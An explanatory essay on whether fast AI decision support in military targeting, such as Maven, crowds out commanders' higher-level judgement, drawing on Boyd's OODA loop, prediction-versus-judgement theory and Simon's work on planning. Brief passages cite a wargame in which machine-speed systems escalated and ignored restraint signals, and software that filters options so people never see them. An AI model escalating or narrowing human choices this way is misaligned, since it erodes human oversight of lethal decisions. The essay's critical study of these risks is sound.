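# When faster decisions from AI make higher-level judgement worse

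## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

AI systems now make or prepare many routine decisions far faster than people can, such as which target to strike, which share order to place or which drug to start. Each falls under a slower, higher-level decision about what the war is for, what a company is worth or what is wrong with the patient. Some worry that making the lower-level decisions quickly leads people to think less, or less well, about the higher-level ones. This worry recurs in military affairs, finance, medicine and management. Others argue that faster lower-level decisions leave more time to think about the higher-level ones.

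For example, the staff of a military headquarters nominate targets by finding things worth striking, checking what they are and submitting them for approval. New software cuts this work from hours to minutes. The commander still has one day to decide whether the bombing campaign makes sense at all, but that day now includes many more nominations to approve and damage reports to read, so the decision about the campaign may get only the time left over.

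The commander's deadline is an illustration, but the time saved is real. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a speech by Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, about Maven, the agency's imagery-analysis software. In an exercise, one targeting cell using Maven cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes. Maven had 20,000 active users at the time. By September 2026, the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

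### Levels of decision

Military writers divide decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern how to fight a single engagement, such as which vehicle to hit and with which weapon. Strategic decisions concern the purpose of the war and whether to continue it. Operational decisions lie between these two levels and concern how to combine battles, strikes and supplies into a campaign that should serve the strategic purpose.

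A lower-level decision is a choice made within a given goal and a given description of the problem. Higher-level judgement means deciding what the goal is, what kind of problem this is, and whether to continue, change course or stop. The difference does not depend on rank. A general who approves the hundredth radar site of the week is making a lower-level decision. A corporal who doubts that the crowd at a checkpoint is hostile is exercising higher-level judgement.

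Both kinds of work can occur inside one process. Defense One (2026) lists stages of American targeting: a specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer tells the commander the consequences of various strikes, a plans directorate turns the target database into a war plan, and an operations staff turns that plan into orders for flying units. Maven compresses at least some of these stages. Somewhere around the war plan, the work shifts from choosing targets to designing a campaign, and a staff moving quickly could miss the shift.

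If the claim is right, three activities suffer. Deliberation is weighing reasons and alternatives before choosing, such as when a staff compares more bombing with a blockade or an offer of talks. Reframing is replacing the description of the problem on which the current options are based. For example, an officer might suggest that the enemy is trying only to outlast the exchange of fire, not to win it, in which case a list of missile launchers addresses the wrong problem. Dissent is disagreement voiced by someone inside the process before the decision is final. Any one of these can fail while the others continue. A staff may deliberate and argue at length over options that all rest on the same mistaken view of the problem.

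### What decision-support software speeds up

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data, ranks options or recommends actions while a person formally decides. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) contrasts such systems with automated weapons, which have some ability to select or engage targets by themselves. Decision-support systems are central to most modern militaries.

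Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, define these systems by six functions. The software takes in and organises data of all kinds, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays and reports, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, gives different staffs a common body of knowledge, and connects to existing systems so nobody has to enter the same data twice. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how this worked once Maven incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude in late 2024. Commanders could generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

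Military writers often describe such work with the OODA loop, the American colonel John Boyd's account of decision as observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) says decision support mainly helps with observing and orienting, where software turns raw intelligence into a coherent picture. Software can also help with deciding, by generating and ranking courses of action. The paper separates software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets, because a nomination lets people hand over part of the most serious choice, about who might live or die. All of these tasks are separate from deciding what the campaign is for.

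Speeding up one step can also shift the bottleneck to another. For example, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that faster artillery targeting makes guns run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too. Planners can predict that shortage by counting shells, but it would be much harder for them to notice that too little thought was going into the campaign.

### Prediction and judgement

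The economist Avi Goldfarb and the international relations scholar Jon Lindsay offer the most useful theory of what happens to human thinking when machines take over part of a decision. Their paper *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) treats AI as a cheaper form of statistical prediction. Prediction here means filling in missing information from the data at hand, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting next week's weather. Judgement means specifying payoffs, or how much each possible result matters.

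*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, illustrates the division between prediction and judgement with an umbrella. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying the umbrella. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nuisance of carrying it counts as 1 and getting soaked counts as 5. If the chance of rain is *q*, the expected harm of leaving the umbrella at home is 5*q*, so carrying it is better when *q* is above 20 per cent. A better forecast improves the estimate of *q*, but weather data can't determine the 5 or the 1.

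When a good becomes cheaper, the goods that people use with it become more valuable, as when cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay infer that human judgement becomes more important in war as AI makes prediction easier. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they add that each time machines historically replaced people in one part of the decision cycle, other parts came under stress and often needed more human labour.

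This theory is compatible with the worry about speed, because cheaper prediction raises the demand for judgement without increasing the supply. A headquarters that needs more judgement may hire and train for it, or may spread the same few senior people over more decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect of cheaper prediction on decision-making "indeterminate". *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) models a person choosing between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation. Working out the risky action's payoff takes effort for each possible situation. In this model, prediction and judgement support each other only as long as judgement is not too difficult. That limit matters for strategy and command, where Goldfarb and Lindsay say judgement is difficult and data are sparse. They expect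 machines to do best in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and the goals are clear.

Their judgement also differs somewhat from higher-level judgement. Deciding whether attacking one radar is worth the risk to the clinic beside it requires a judgement about payoffs, but it is still a lower-level decision if the campaign's aims are fixed. Reframing does more than attach values to a list of possible situations, because it may show that the list is wrong. Sometimes a commander can specify the judgement in advance, as a rule that machines then apply to many cases. This saves labour but multiplies the consequences of a bad rule.

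The division between machine prediction and human judgement may not hold up in practice either. According to an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, it will blur as commanders come to depend on AI. For example, when a model ranks a list by "strategic importance", the ranking already includes a judgement about what is important, which came from a person or from the model's training.

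### Two effects of haste

Public debate about fast AI often conflates two harms. One is the haste error, a mistake in the fast decision itself. For example, staff approve a target without checking it properly, and the building turns out to be a school. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026. Defense One drew a similar lesson from a strike on a girls' school during the Iran war. Automation bias, which means accepting a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong, produces the same kind of error.

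The other harm is crowding out, which is the loss of attention, time or incentive for one task because another has become faster, cheaper or more plentiful. Here every radar station may have been correctly identified, reviewed by lawyers and hit as intended. The loss occurs if nobody with the authority to stop the campaign has properly asked whether destroying radar stations brings the end of the war any closer. The claim examined here is about crowding out, so evidence of haste errors, however grave, does not establish it.

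The difference matters in practice because a cure for haste errors could make crowding out worse. More checks on each target would reduce haste errors, but if senior officers carry out those checks, they have even less time for the campaign as a whole. Haste errors can also counteract crowding out, since a shocking mistake may force leaders to reconsider a policy they would have left alone after a run of accurate strikes.

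Even careful statements of the worry blend the two. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, argues that faster decision cycles threaten the space for deliberation, and draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick intuition and slow analysis. Part of the argument is about questioning assumptions, which belongs to higher-level judgement. But Drinkall defines meaningful deliberation as an operator's ability to assess and compare the courses of action that an AI proposes, and an operator could do that well without ever asking whether the aim was sensible. The experiment in the same work recorded how often language models chose civilian targets in 90 simulated crises. No human staff took part, so the experiment did not measure the effect of speed on their deliberation.

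### The rival prediction

Many of the people who buy and run these systems expect the opposite result. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told the media that AI tools sift huge amounts of data in seconds, which helps commanders "cut through the noise" and decide better and sooner than their opponents (Sandboxx, *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*). Drinkall quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former US deputy secretary of defence, as saying that AI can improve both the quality and the speed of commanders' decisions.

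This optimism has a good argument behind it. Much staff work consists of finding, copying and reformatting information, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of what planners need is in slides and unit-specific spreadsheets. American air planners need 72 hours to prepare a day's flights, so they begin Thursday's plan on Monday, before anyone knows what will happen on Tuesday and Wednesday. If software cut this to 24 hours, the commander could deliberate for two more days before committing, and a change of mind would waste less work. The software might also help with reframing, since it could alert a senior commander to unusual enemy behaviour.

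On this view, doing lower-level work faster frees time for higher-level thinking. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco accordingly expect processes to become faster and need fewer people without losing quality or human judgement. This is a forecast, because the air-planning system they describe does not yet exist. The best-known figure they cite does come from experience. In 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. But sensors, networks and weapons all changed in those 19 years. The comparison also measures labour saved rather than any gain in higher-level thinking. An army could give some of the other 1,980 people time to study whether its campaign was working, but it could equally send them elsewhere or ask the remaining 20 to nominate more targets.

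The optimists and the worriers can agree that software frees time. They disagree about how people use that time, which is a factual question.

### Three tests for the evidence

The first thing to establish is whether lower-level decisions actually got faster, because if they didn't, poor judgement must have another cause. Announcements are a poor guide, since a faster step does not guarantee a faster process. Whitworth's figure covers one cell in one exercise, and Whitworth ran the agency responsible for the software. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt the premise that AI speeds things up. They expect it to make military organisations more complex and to bring more delay and confusion, because faster or more precise operations need more coordination.

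Evidence for the claim should measure outcomes at the higher level. Targets struck per day, minutes to approval and errors per strike all describe lower-level decisions. Better measures would include how many real alternatives a staff considered, whether anyone objected before the decision and whether the objection changed anything, and how long a command kept to a plan after evidence showed it was failing. In a market, one could measure how well share prices predict later earnings, and in a hospital, how often further tests overturn the first diagnosis. Victory or defeat is a rough measure at best, because it also depends on things other than judgement, including luck.

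The hardest test to pass is whether a comparison rules out other causes. Emergencies shorten deadlines and strain judgement with or without software, and they are also when organisations turn to faster tools. Poor judgement in a hurried headquarters is therefore weak evidence about the effect of its software. Stronger evidence would compare similar units with and without the faster system, or the same unit before and after a change whose timing was unrelated to the pressure of events. The ideal experiment would give two staffs the same campaign and the same single day, speed up target nomination for only one of them, and record which staff first noticed that the campaign was failing.

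## Did John Boyd teach that the faster side wins?

John Boyd praised speed, but over time he put more weight on orientation, the mental picture through which people interpret what they observe. In his later view, a staff with the wrong picture can decide very quickly and still lose. Arguments for faster military decisions often appeal to a popular version of his theory, in which both sides in a conflict go round his OODA loop and the faster side wins. In that version, software that cuts targeting from hours to minutes would be an advantage almost by definition.

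### From air combat to strategy

Boyd flew briefly in the Korean War, taught air combat for six years and later helped to design fighters. After his death, Air University Press collected his briefings as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018). They begin with the fighter he wanted, which could both gain and lose energy faster than an opponent. Its pilot could slow down so abruptly that an attacker behind flew past. Boyd called these sudden changes fast transients, and even in a dogfight the advantage he had in mind sometimes came from slowing down.

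Boyd's essay "Destruction and Creation" (1976) is about how people form and replace ideas. According to a reader's comment on *Bookends* (2016), a post on a website about Boyd's work, the essay never mentions an OODA loop. The same reader says that in a 1977 interview Boyd spoke of observing, deciding and acting, and that he added orientation over the next few years.

The full four-part name appears in "Patterns of Conflict", a long briefing on military history whose best-known version dates from 1986. Boyd wrote there that to win, a side should "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm" than its adversaries "or, better yet, get inside" their loop. Tempo is the rate at which an organisation decides and acts, usually judged relative to an opponent. Getting inside the opponent's loop means changing the situation faster than the opponent can make sense of it. Boyd's main example was blitzkrieg, in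 which German armoured columns broke through a front and drove deep into the rear, cutting communications and confusing the enemy's commanders.

On one slide in the briefing, Boyd described how lower-level decisions relate to higher-level judgement. Every level of an army, from the platoon to the theatre of war, has its own loop, and the loops get longer towards the top because senior commanders have more events to consider. Boyd wanted the faster rhythm of the lower levels to work within the slower rhythm of the higher ones. He did not suggest on this slide that a theatre commander should decide as fast as a platoon leader.

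Boyd recommended keeping the levels coordinated through the German practice of treating a mission as a contract. The superior says what to achieve and the subordinate chooses how. Before agreeing, the subordinate may object that the mission doesn't fit the situation or that the resources are too small. This lets the subordinate dispute whether a mission is feasible, but Boyd's slide does not extend that right to disputing whether it is worth carrying out.

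### The full diagram

Boyd talked about the loop for about twenty years before he drew it. His only finished sketch of it appears in "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a four-slide summary from June 1995. In *Boyd's OODA Loop* (2020), Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd on some of the drafts, contrasts this sketch with the familiar circle, in which each of the four steps leads only to the next.

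A soldier at a checkpoint sees a car approaching fast. In Boyd's sketch, observation includes the car, any outside information such as a radio warning, and the driver's response to whatever the soldiers have already done. These observations feed into orientation, which has five connected parts: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and a process of analysis and synthesis that takes ideas apart and recombines them. The soldier may take the driver for an attacker or for a frightened parent heading to a hospital, depending on these parts.

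Orientation feeds forward into decision, which Boyd also labelled "hypothesis". The soldier might suppose that the driver hasn't noticed the checkpoint. Decision leads to action, which Boyd also labelled "test". The soldier could test the hypothesis by firing a warning flare, and if the car brakes, the hypothesis becomes more plausible. Feedback paths carry the results of deciding and acting back to observation, where they can change what the soldier thinks the car is doing.

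Two more arrows, both labelled "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One goes straight to action, with no separate decision. A well-drilled soldier, for example, takes cover at the sound of a shot without comparing options. Richards says most actions in a fight should flow this way, from a repertoire built up in training. The other arrow goes back to observation, because what people already believe affects what they look for and notice. In one psychology experiment, many viewers of a ball game didn't see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the players.

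Richards admits that the direct link from orientation to action has limits. Using nuclear weapons, spending money and assigning missions at the start of an operation all require explicit decisions. The link also fails when members of a team lack shared experience. A team that only rehearses its existing repertoire becomes predictable, so it also needs the slower process of forming and testing hypotheses to invent new actions.

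In the simple circular version of the loop, extra time spent orienting delays every later step. Richards argues that Boyd's version removes this trade-off because acting and learning happen at the same time. That is plausible for a large organisation in which different people do the two jobs, but less so for a single commander, who can't study the campaign while approving a target.

### Rebuilding the picture

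Boyd thought orientation shaped every other part of the loop, so an error there would spread to what people noticed, chose and did. He also thought no picture of the world stayed accurate for long, because the world changes and opponents try to mislead. "Destruction and Creation" describes the remedy as breaking existing ideas into pieces and building new ones from the parts, which is reframing in the terms used here. His example was a snowmobile, made by separating skis, an outboard motor, bicycle handlebars and tank treads from the things they belong to and combining them.

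Boyd borrowed three results from mathematics and physics to argue that people can't do this by looking inward. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Werner Heisenberg showed that there is a limit to how precisely anyone can measure a particle's position and momentum together. The second law of thermodynamics is that disorder in a closed system tends to grow. Boyd concluded that an organisation that assesses itself only from inside will become more confused. This is an analogy, not a proof, because Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems and not to organisations. But the practical advice doesn't depend on the analogy, because an organisation that checks its beliefs only against reports filtered by those same beliefs will have trouble finding its mistakes.

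Boyd found a civilian example in the car industry. In *The OODA Loop and Lean*, Richards and Rivera transcribe the notes he wrote in his copy of a book about Toyota. He thought the Japanese were "totally inside" Detroit's loop because they understood both their own way of thinking and the Americans', while American managers saw Japan only through their own. General Motors had opened a joint plant with Toyota in 1984, so it didn't lack observations, but according to a radio report that Richards and Rivera quote, it didn't take the lessons seriously for 15 years. At a 1988 conference, Boyd defined agility partly as being able to "transition from one orientation to another", which is a different skill from going round one loop quickly.

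### Speeding up only observation and action

Suppose software helps a staff see and strike faster but doesn't change its orientation. If the staff points its sensors at missile launchers and counts the ones it destroys, while the enemy is only trying to outlast the bombing, every successful strike will still look like progress. Richards calls this pattern "incestuous amplification", in which a belief leads people to observe data that confirm it, and the data then strengthen the belief.

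Speed could increase the harm from a mistake. In a made-up example, a staff that reviews its assumptions once a week launches 70 strikes between reviews at 10 strikes a day, and 700 at 100 a day, all based on the same mistake. Richards writes that when nobody learns anything from the loop, "going faster just wastes more, more quickly".

But acting faster also produces more evidence, which could help the staff reorient. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Honda and Yamaha competed for first place in the motorcycle market. Over 18 months Honda introduced 113 new models and Yamaha 37, and Yamaha gave up. Richards thinks the number of models mattered less than what Honda learned from each about its customers' tastes, though he doubts that Honda could have learned as much without launching so many. The staff might learn something from the 700 strikes too, if the damage reports covered the enemy's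 intentions as well as its launchers, and if someone who could change the campaign had time to read them. We can't tell from Boyd's diagram whether fast lower-level work uses up that time.

### Tempo in doctrine

American doctrine adopted Boyd's ideas about tempo well before he drew the full OODA loop. *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* (Raska, 2025) traces them through the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* of 1989. According to *Warfighting*, whoever consistently decides and acts faster gains a "tremendous, often decisive advantage". In the 1990s, planners of "network-centric warfare" hoped that shared data would speed up decisions across whole forces.

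The same reasoning now supports buying AI. Price (2023) says the OODA loop underlies Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and forces across all the services. In a 2022 report on the plan, the Pentagon proposed using AI to make its decision cycle "faster relative to adversary abilities". Writers in the Chinese army's newspaper have also predicted that AI will automate the loop. Raska describes an emerging version in which machines observe, orient, decide and act "at machine speed", and warns that it could displace human judgement and empathy in ambiguous or escalating situations.

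Richards and Rivera complain that military doctrine reduced Boyd's sketch to four steps and lost sight of how orientation drives it. This is only partly fair, because AirLand Battle and *Warfighting* both came out before the 1995 sketch, and Richards himself recalls that Boyd was still describing the loop as a sequence in 1989. In 1987 Boyd had written that a faster tempo could leave an adversary "disoriented or confused". So people had grounds for taking a lesson about speed from him, although he also talked about shared outlook, deception and trust. The complaint is stronger against recent plans, whose writers could have used the full diagram.

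### Critics and defenders

The British officer Jim Storr argued that armies do not go through the OODA steps one at a time. A division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so a full loop should take at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster than that. Storr inferred that armies observe, orient and act continuously and decide only now and then. "There is no OODA loop," he wrote, and he thought the idea of getting inside an enemy's decision cycle was deeply flawed.

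Richards replies that Boyd never drew the circle Storr criticised, and that the 1995 sketch allows everything to happen at once. This reply accepts Storr's description of how armies work and denies only that it counts against Boyd. The reply doesn't fully defend the idea of getting inside the enemy's loop. Richards says a side is inside whenever it confuses and paralyses its opponent, however one draws the loop. Under this loose definition, people can tell which side was inside only after seeing who became confused, so the phrase describes a success without explaining it.

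Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, reports that other critics find the OODA loop unoriginal, pseudoscientific and hard to falsify. The Dutch military scholar Frans Osinga, whose work on Boyd both Richards and Johnson use, defends him. He says people have mistaken one popular slogan for a much richer theory about how organisations adapt and survive under uncertainty. Johnson agrees and treats the loop as a helpful analogy that Boyd never meant as a tested model. This defence is reasonable, but it limits what anyone can show by citing Boyd, because an analogy can't establish that faster targeting wins wars or that it damages strategy.

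Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that the loop scales up. It suited a duel between two pilots with similar aircraft and few things to watch. A war involves many people with loops of different lengths, and an error in one can spread to others. An adversary may also be thinking about a different problem, so that deciding faster brings little advantage. Daniels wants militaries to judge AI by the quality and timing of decisions as well as their speed. He cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which machine-speed decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines responded poorly to signals of restraint.

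Boyd's slide about levels shows that he had seen part of this problem. But his answer relied on officers who had trained together for years and thought alike, and few coalitions have such officers. His list of blitzkrieg campaigns also supports Daniels. He counts Poland in 1939 and France in 1940 as successes, and Russia in the winter of 1941–42 and the Ardennes in 1944–45 as failures. Germany's fast armoured forces won campaigns, but Germany lost the war. One case with so many causes can't prove that tempo harmed German strategy, but it does show that a country can have excellent tempo and still make disastrous higher-level judgements.

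Johnson himself objects that machine learning cannot supply orientation. It finds patterns in past data, so it does worst when data are scarce, as with nuclear war, or when an enemy does something new. People can reason from a surprising fact to its best explanation and can reconsider their own thinking. They also have to settle questions that no one can answer from data, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives. In a shorter version for CSIS, Johnson adds that generals with live tactical information will be tempted to take over small decisions from afar, although Boyd advised senior commanders not to interfere in them.

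Part of this objection is out of date, because Johnson was writing in 2022 about systems built for narrow tasks. General-purpose language models can now generate rival explanations for unfamiliar events and arguments against a plan, so they can contribute to orientation when somebody prompts them to. The objections about goals and the shortage of data on nuclear war still hold.

In *Untying the OODA Loop*, Sam White (2026) of the US Army War College says he thinks AI is removing the loop altogether, in three stages. Software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, as when an F-35 fighter combines its sensor feeds into one picture on the pilot's visor. Then it anticipates what the enemy will do. Finally it predicts and acts, firing automatically once its confidence passes a threshold that a person set beforehand. The Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome already defend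 against missiles in roughly this way. White worries that these systems act on a prediction without understanding the reason for it, so an enemy could deceive them, or two automated forces could escalate a crisis before any leader noticed.

One reader of White's article replied that instant recognition is a better form of observation, and that it may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up. The reader added that a confidence score reflects choices people made long before the battle, such as how they labelled the training data. Boyd's own diagram already allows for skipping the decision step, with an arrow from orientation straight to action. But a trained crew can stop when something feels wrong, and a fixed threshold doesn't provide that check, so the commander has to anticipate the exceptions. White therefore wants commanders to demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis, accept less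 in fast defensive fighting, and make restraint the default when the system is unsure.

### When slowing down helps

Richards gives two situations in which the slower side wins. In a deception, the deceiver wants its opponent to decide quickly, while the false impression lasts. In a sword fight, the master may stand still while the attacker rushes in, then strike once. In both cases the patient side understands what is happening and benefits from its opponent's speed. Insurgents also often draw out a war against a stronger army to create better conditions for acting later. Richards therefore advises first gaining an advantage in understanding, for example by surprise or deception, and raising the tempo only when the opponent begins to lag.

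Delaying decisions can even shorten a project. Ward, Liker and colleagues wrote in 1995 about carmakers that postponed design decisions, and Richards concludes from their work that a company can finish sooner by making choices it never has to revisit. Boyd's editor, Grant Hammond, says Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. Osinga, in a passage on Richards's website, says it is basically enough to create an initial advantage and stop the opponent from compensating for it. A side might do both with one well-timed move.

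### The price of delay

The best argument for speed is that a thinking opponent uses whatever time it gets. Boyd quoted the German general Günther Blumentritt's principle that "each minute ahead of the enemy is an advantage". A gap in a front closes when reserves arrive, and Yamaha would probably have caught up with Honda's designs eventually. In cyber defence, defenders may have less time than a meeting takes. Kallberg's *In an evaporating OODA loop, time is of the essence* (2020) warns that defenders assume they will have time to analyse an attack, while machine-speed attacks are taking that time away.

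Whether a commander should wait depends on how much more study would help and how likely the opportunity is to disappear in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack now has a 60 per cent chance of success, and that another day of study would raise this to 80 per cent. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the opportunity disappears during that day, waiting gives a 56 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.7), so the commander should attack now. The two choices are equal if the chance of losing the opportunity is 25 per cent, and waiting is better if it is lower.

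The harm from waiting usually differs between levels. A mobile launcher may drive away in ten minutes, but there will usually still be time tomorrow to consider whether destroying launchers will end the war. Some higher-level decisions are also urgent, such as whether to accept an offer of talks that expires at midnight. Fast action at the lower level can also leave more time to think at the higher one. An air-defence battery that stops a missile in seconds may spare a government from having to decide within hours how to respond to the destruction of a city.

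## How could faster small decisions crowd out larger ones?

If software saves a staff several hours of work, its commander could have more time to think about the campaign. Faster work crowds out that thinking only if something uses up the saved hours or makes them less useful. The extra output might overload the person who reviews it. Managers might start to see deliberation as the cause of delay. Routine work might take priority over planning, the software might determine which options people consider, or people near a deadline might become less willing to hear objections. Each mechanism has a different remedy. Some are supported mostly by arithmetic or argument, while psychologists have tested the effect of deadlines on dissent.

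### Overloading the reviewer

Suppose a commander personally reviews every strike request, taking 6 minutes on average, and so can handle at most 10 an hour. Requests arrive at random, averaging 8 an hour, so the commander is busy for 48 minutes of each hour on average and free for 12. Some requests still have to wait because they arrive close together. In the simplest model of a queue, where review times also vary at random, the mean time from a request's arrival to the decision is 1 divided by the difference between the two hourly rates. Here that is 1/(10 − 8) hours, or 30 minutes.

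Now suppose new software lets the staff submit 9.5 requests an hour. This is only 19 per cent more, but the commander's free time drops to 3 minutes an hour and the mean time to clear a request rises to 1/(10 − 9.5), or 2 hours. On average, 19 requests are waiting or under review, up from 4. Above 10 an hour, the backlog keeps growing unless the commander spends less time on each request. At 20 an hour, reviews would have to average less than 3 minutes.

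The commander's free time also comes in short stretches. At 8 requests an hour, a stretch lasts 7.5 minutes on average, and one of half an hour or more comes only about once in 34 hours of duty. At 9.5 requests an hour, one that long comes about once in 243 hours. A commander who thinks about the campaign only when no request is waiting will rarely get an unbroken half-hour to do it.

Software could also save the commander time. If it assembled the evidence for each request so well that a careful review took 3 minutes, 9.5 requests an hour would leave 31.5 minutes free. The commander loses time only if the number of requests grows by a larger factor than the speed of reviewing. Tools that help the staff nominate targets but don't help anyone check them are therefore the most likely to cause overload.

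Even then, a headquarters has several ways to prevent it. It could cap the number of requests, or split them between two reviewers, which would also leave each with 31.5 minutes free. The commander could refuse to look at requests for one hour a day, though some moving targets would be lost. If overload causes the damage to higher-level judgement, that damage should appear quite suddenly as the workload approaches the limit, and it should be small where one person reviews requests and another thinks about the campaign.

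### Deliberation as the delay

Deliberation can also shrink when nobody is overloaded. Suppose staff work on a plan takes 8 hours and the commander then deliberates for 2, which is 20 per cent of the 10-hour total. If software makes the staff work ten times faster, that work takes 48 minutes and the whole process takes 2.8 hours. The commander's 2 hours of deliberation are now 71 per cent of the total.

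Nothing has got worse so far, but to an officer whose job is to shorten the process further, the commander's deliberation is now the obvious thing to cut. Halving it would originally have reduced the total time by 10 per cent, and would now reduce it by 36 per cent. Making the staff work another ten times faster would save only about 43 minutes.

The US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, has created incentives of roughly this kind. In a January memo on AI strategy, its secretary ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for seven leading AI projects. One is developing AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memo also set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

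The barriers listed in the memo are mostly administrative, such as slow contracting, hiring and data sharing, and the memo calls for measures of mission impact as well as speed. It does not tell commanders to deliberate less. But it also lists testing and certification as barriers, and these are the steps where someone asks whether a system is fit to use at all. If an office measures how long campaign planning takes but not how good the plans are, the time a commander spends doubting a plan will count against the office.

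*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes the same pressure from inside the military. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, thinks people under operational pressure increasingly treat human judgement as "the bottleneck to remove rather than the safeguard to preserve". He offers this as an observation and doesn't give figures for how long commanders deliberated before and after they got faster tools, which would test it. If this mechanism is at work, commanders should deliberate for fewer hours once staff work speeds up, even in a headquarters with time to spare.

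A simple remedy is to stop counting deliberation as part of the cycle, or to set a minimum time for it that only an outside deadline can override. This could also protect some wasted time. If one of the two hours is spent waiting for a general to become available, cutting that hour does no harm.

### Routine work and planning

Gresham's law is that bad money drives out good. When worn and sound coins have the same face value, people spend the worn ones and keep the sound ones, so the sound ones disappear from use. The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon applied the idea to planning in *Organizations* (1958), arguing that routine activity tends to drive out planning.

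Simon explained the reasoning in a later essay, "Strategy and Organizational Evolution", which is excerpted in Farnam Street's *The Inevitable Failure of Organizational Planning*. Managers never have enough time and attention for everything that might matter, so they have to choose. Everyday business and crises come with deadlines and priorities, while long-range questions usually don't. A manager who always does the most urgent thing next may never reach the long-range questions, even though nobody decided they were unimportant.

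This differs from overload because spare time may not solve it. In the queue example, a commander with 30 free minutes an hour can think about the campaign. If Simon is right, the commander may well spend that time on other small matters with deadlines, such as tomorrow's briefing. More free time won't be enough if routine work fills every free hour. A stock analyst with a constant supply of short-term data may feel a similar pull towards short-term forecasts.

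Faster software should help planning if it completes routine tasks that would otherwise compete for people's attention. But it makes the problem worse if it produces more items that each need a human answer by a certain time. Requests to strike mobile launchers have such deadlines, whereas the question of whether destroying launchers will end the war can always be postponed.

The loss may be hard to notice, because everything that has a deadline still gets done. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and counts being unable to change one's goals as one way of losing it. By this definition, a headquarters that achieves all its goals but never gets round to reconsidering them has lost some control, even if the software does exactly what its users ask.

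Simon gave two reasons why setting up a separate unit that only plans often fails to solve this problem. If the planners are good, senior managers and other departments keep asking for their advice, and the planners end up with short deadlines too. If the organisation isolates them to prevent this, their plans have little influence, because people who took no part in the planning find the results hard to understand and accept.

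Simon recommended rotating people between planning and operations, with senior managers watching the balance between the two. He also thought that working closely with manufacturing engineers might distract designers from inventing new things. Japanese manufacturers brought new products to market quickly by involving manufacturing engineers in design almost from the start, but this drew some of the designers' attention to manufacturing problems.

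Simon argues from experience of organisations, and the essay contains no measurements of how managers' time shifted. His account is plausible, partly because most people have seen it happen at work. It also suggests an easy experiment, in which a headquarters sets a fixed date for the question "should we continue this campaign?", names an officer who has to answer it, and checks whether the question then gets more attention.

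### Options that never reach the commander

Simon also wrote that choosing is only the final stage of a decision, and rarely the most important. Before anyone can choose, someone has to notice that there is a choice to make and come up with possible actions. If software does this earlier work, the commander may consider only what the software supplied, even with plenty of time.

Talbert calls this the triage trap and says that what the system "filters out disappears". A targeting screen might be full of buildings and heat signatures while the aircraft have a few minutes of fuel left. If the software highlights one building, the commander can approve or refuse the strike, but doesn't see the other candidates, the competing explanations of the data, or the possibility of not striking anything.

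The triage trap is different from automation bias. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews trusted their system's automatic classifications over contradictory human observations, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Talbert points out that the crews could see the contrary evidence but gave it too little weight. Someone in the triage trap never sees the evidence, so training people to be sceptical of the highlighted option doesn't show them the missing ones.

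Talbert gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team used AI to watch hotel cameras for a member of the opposing team, who left through a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's feed below others where it had more confident matches. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that they had left. Talbert says the story illustrates the pattern but doesn't prove it.

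A slow human staff filters options too. A commander who receives three courses of action usually doesn't see the ten that the staff rejected. But the officers who rejected them remember them, and one may bring an idea back when circumstances change. If software discards the options in a second, perhaps nobody knows they existed. Speed also leaves the commander less time to ask what else was possible. The trap can arise without AI, but fast AI probably makes it harder to escape.

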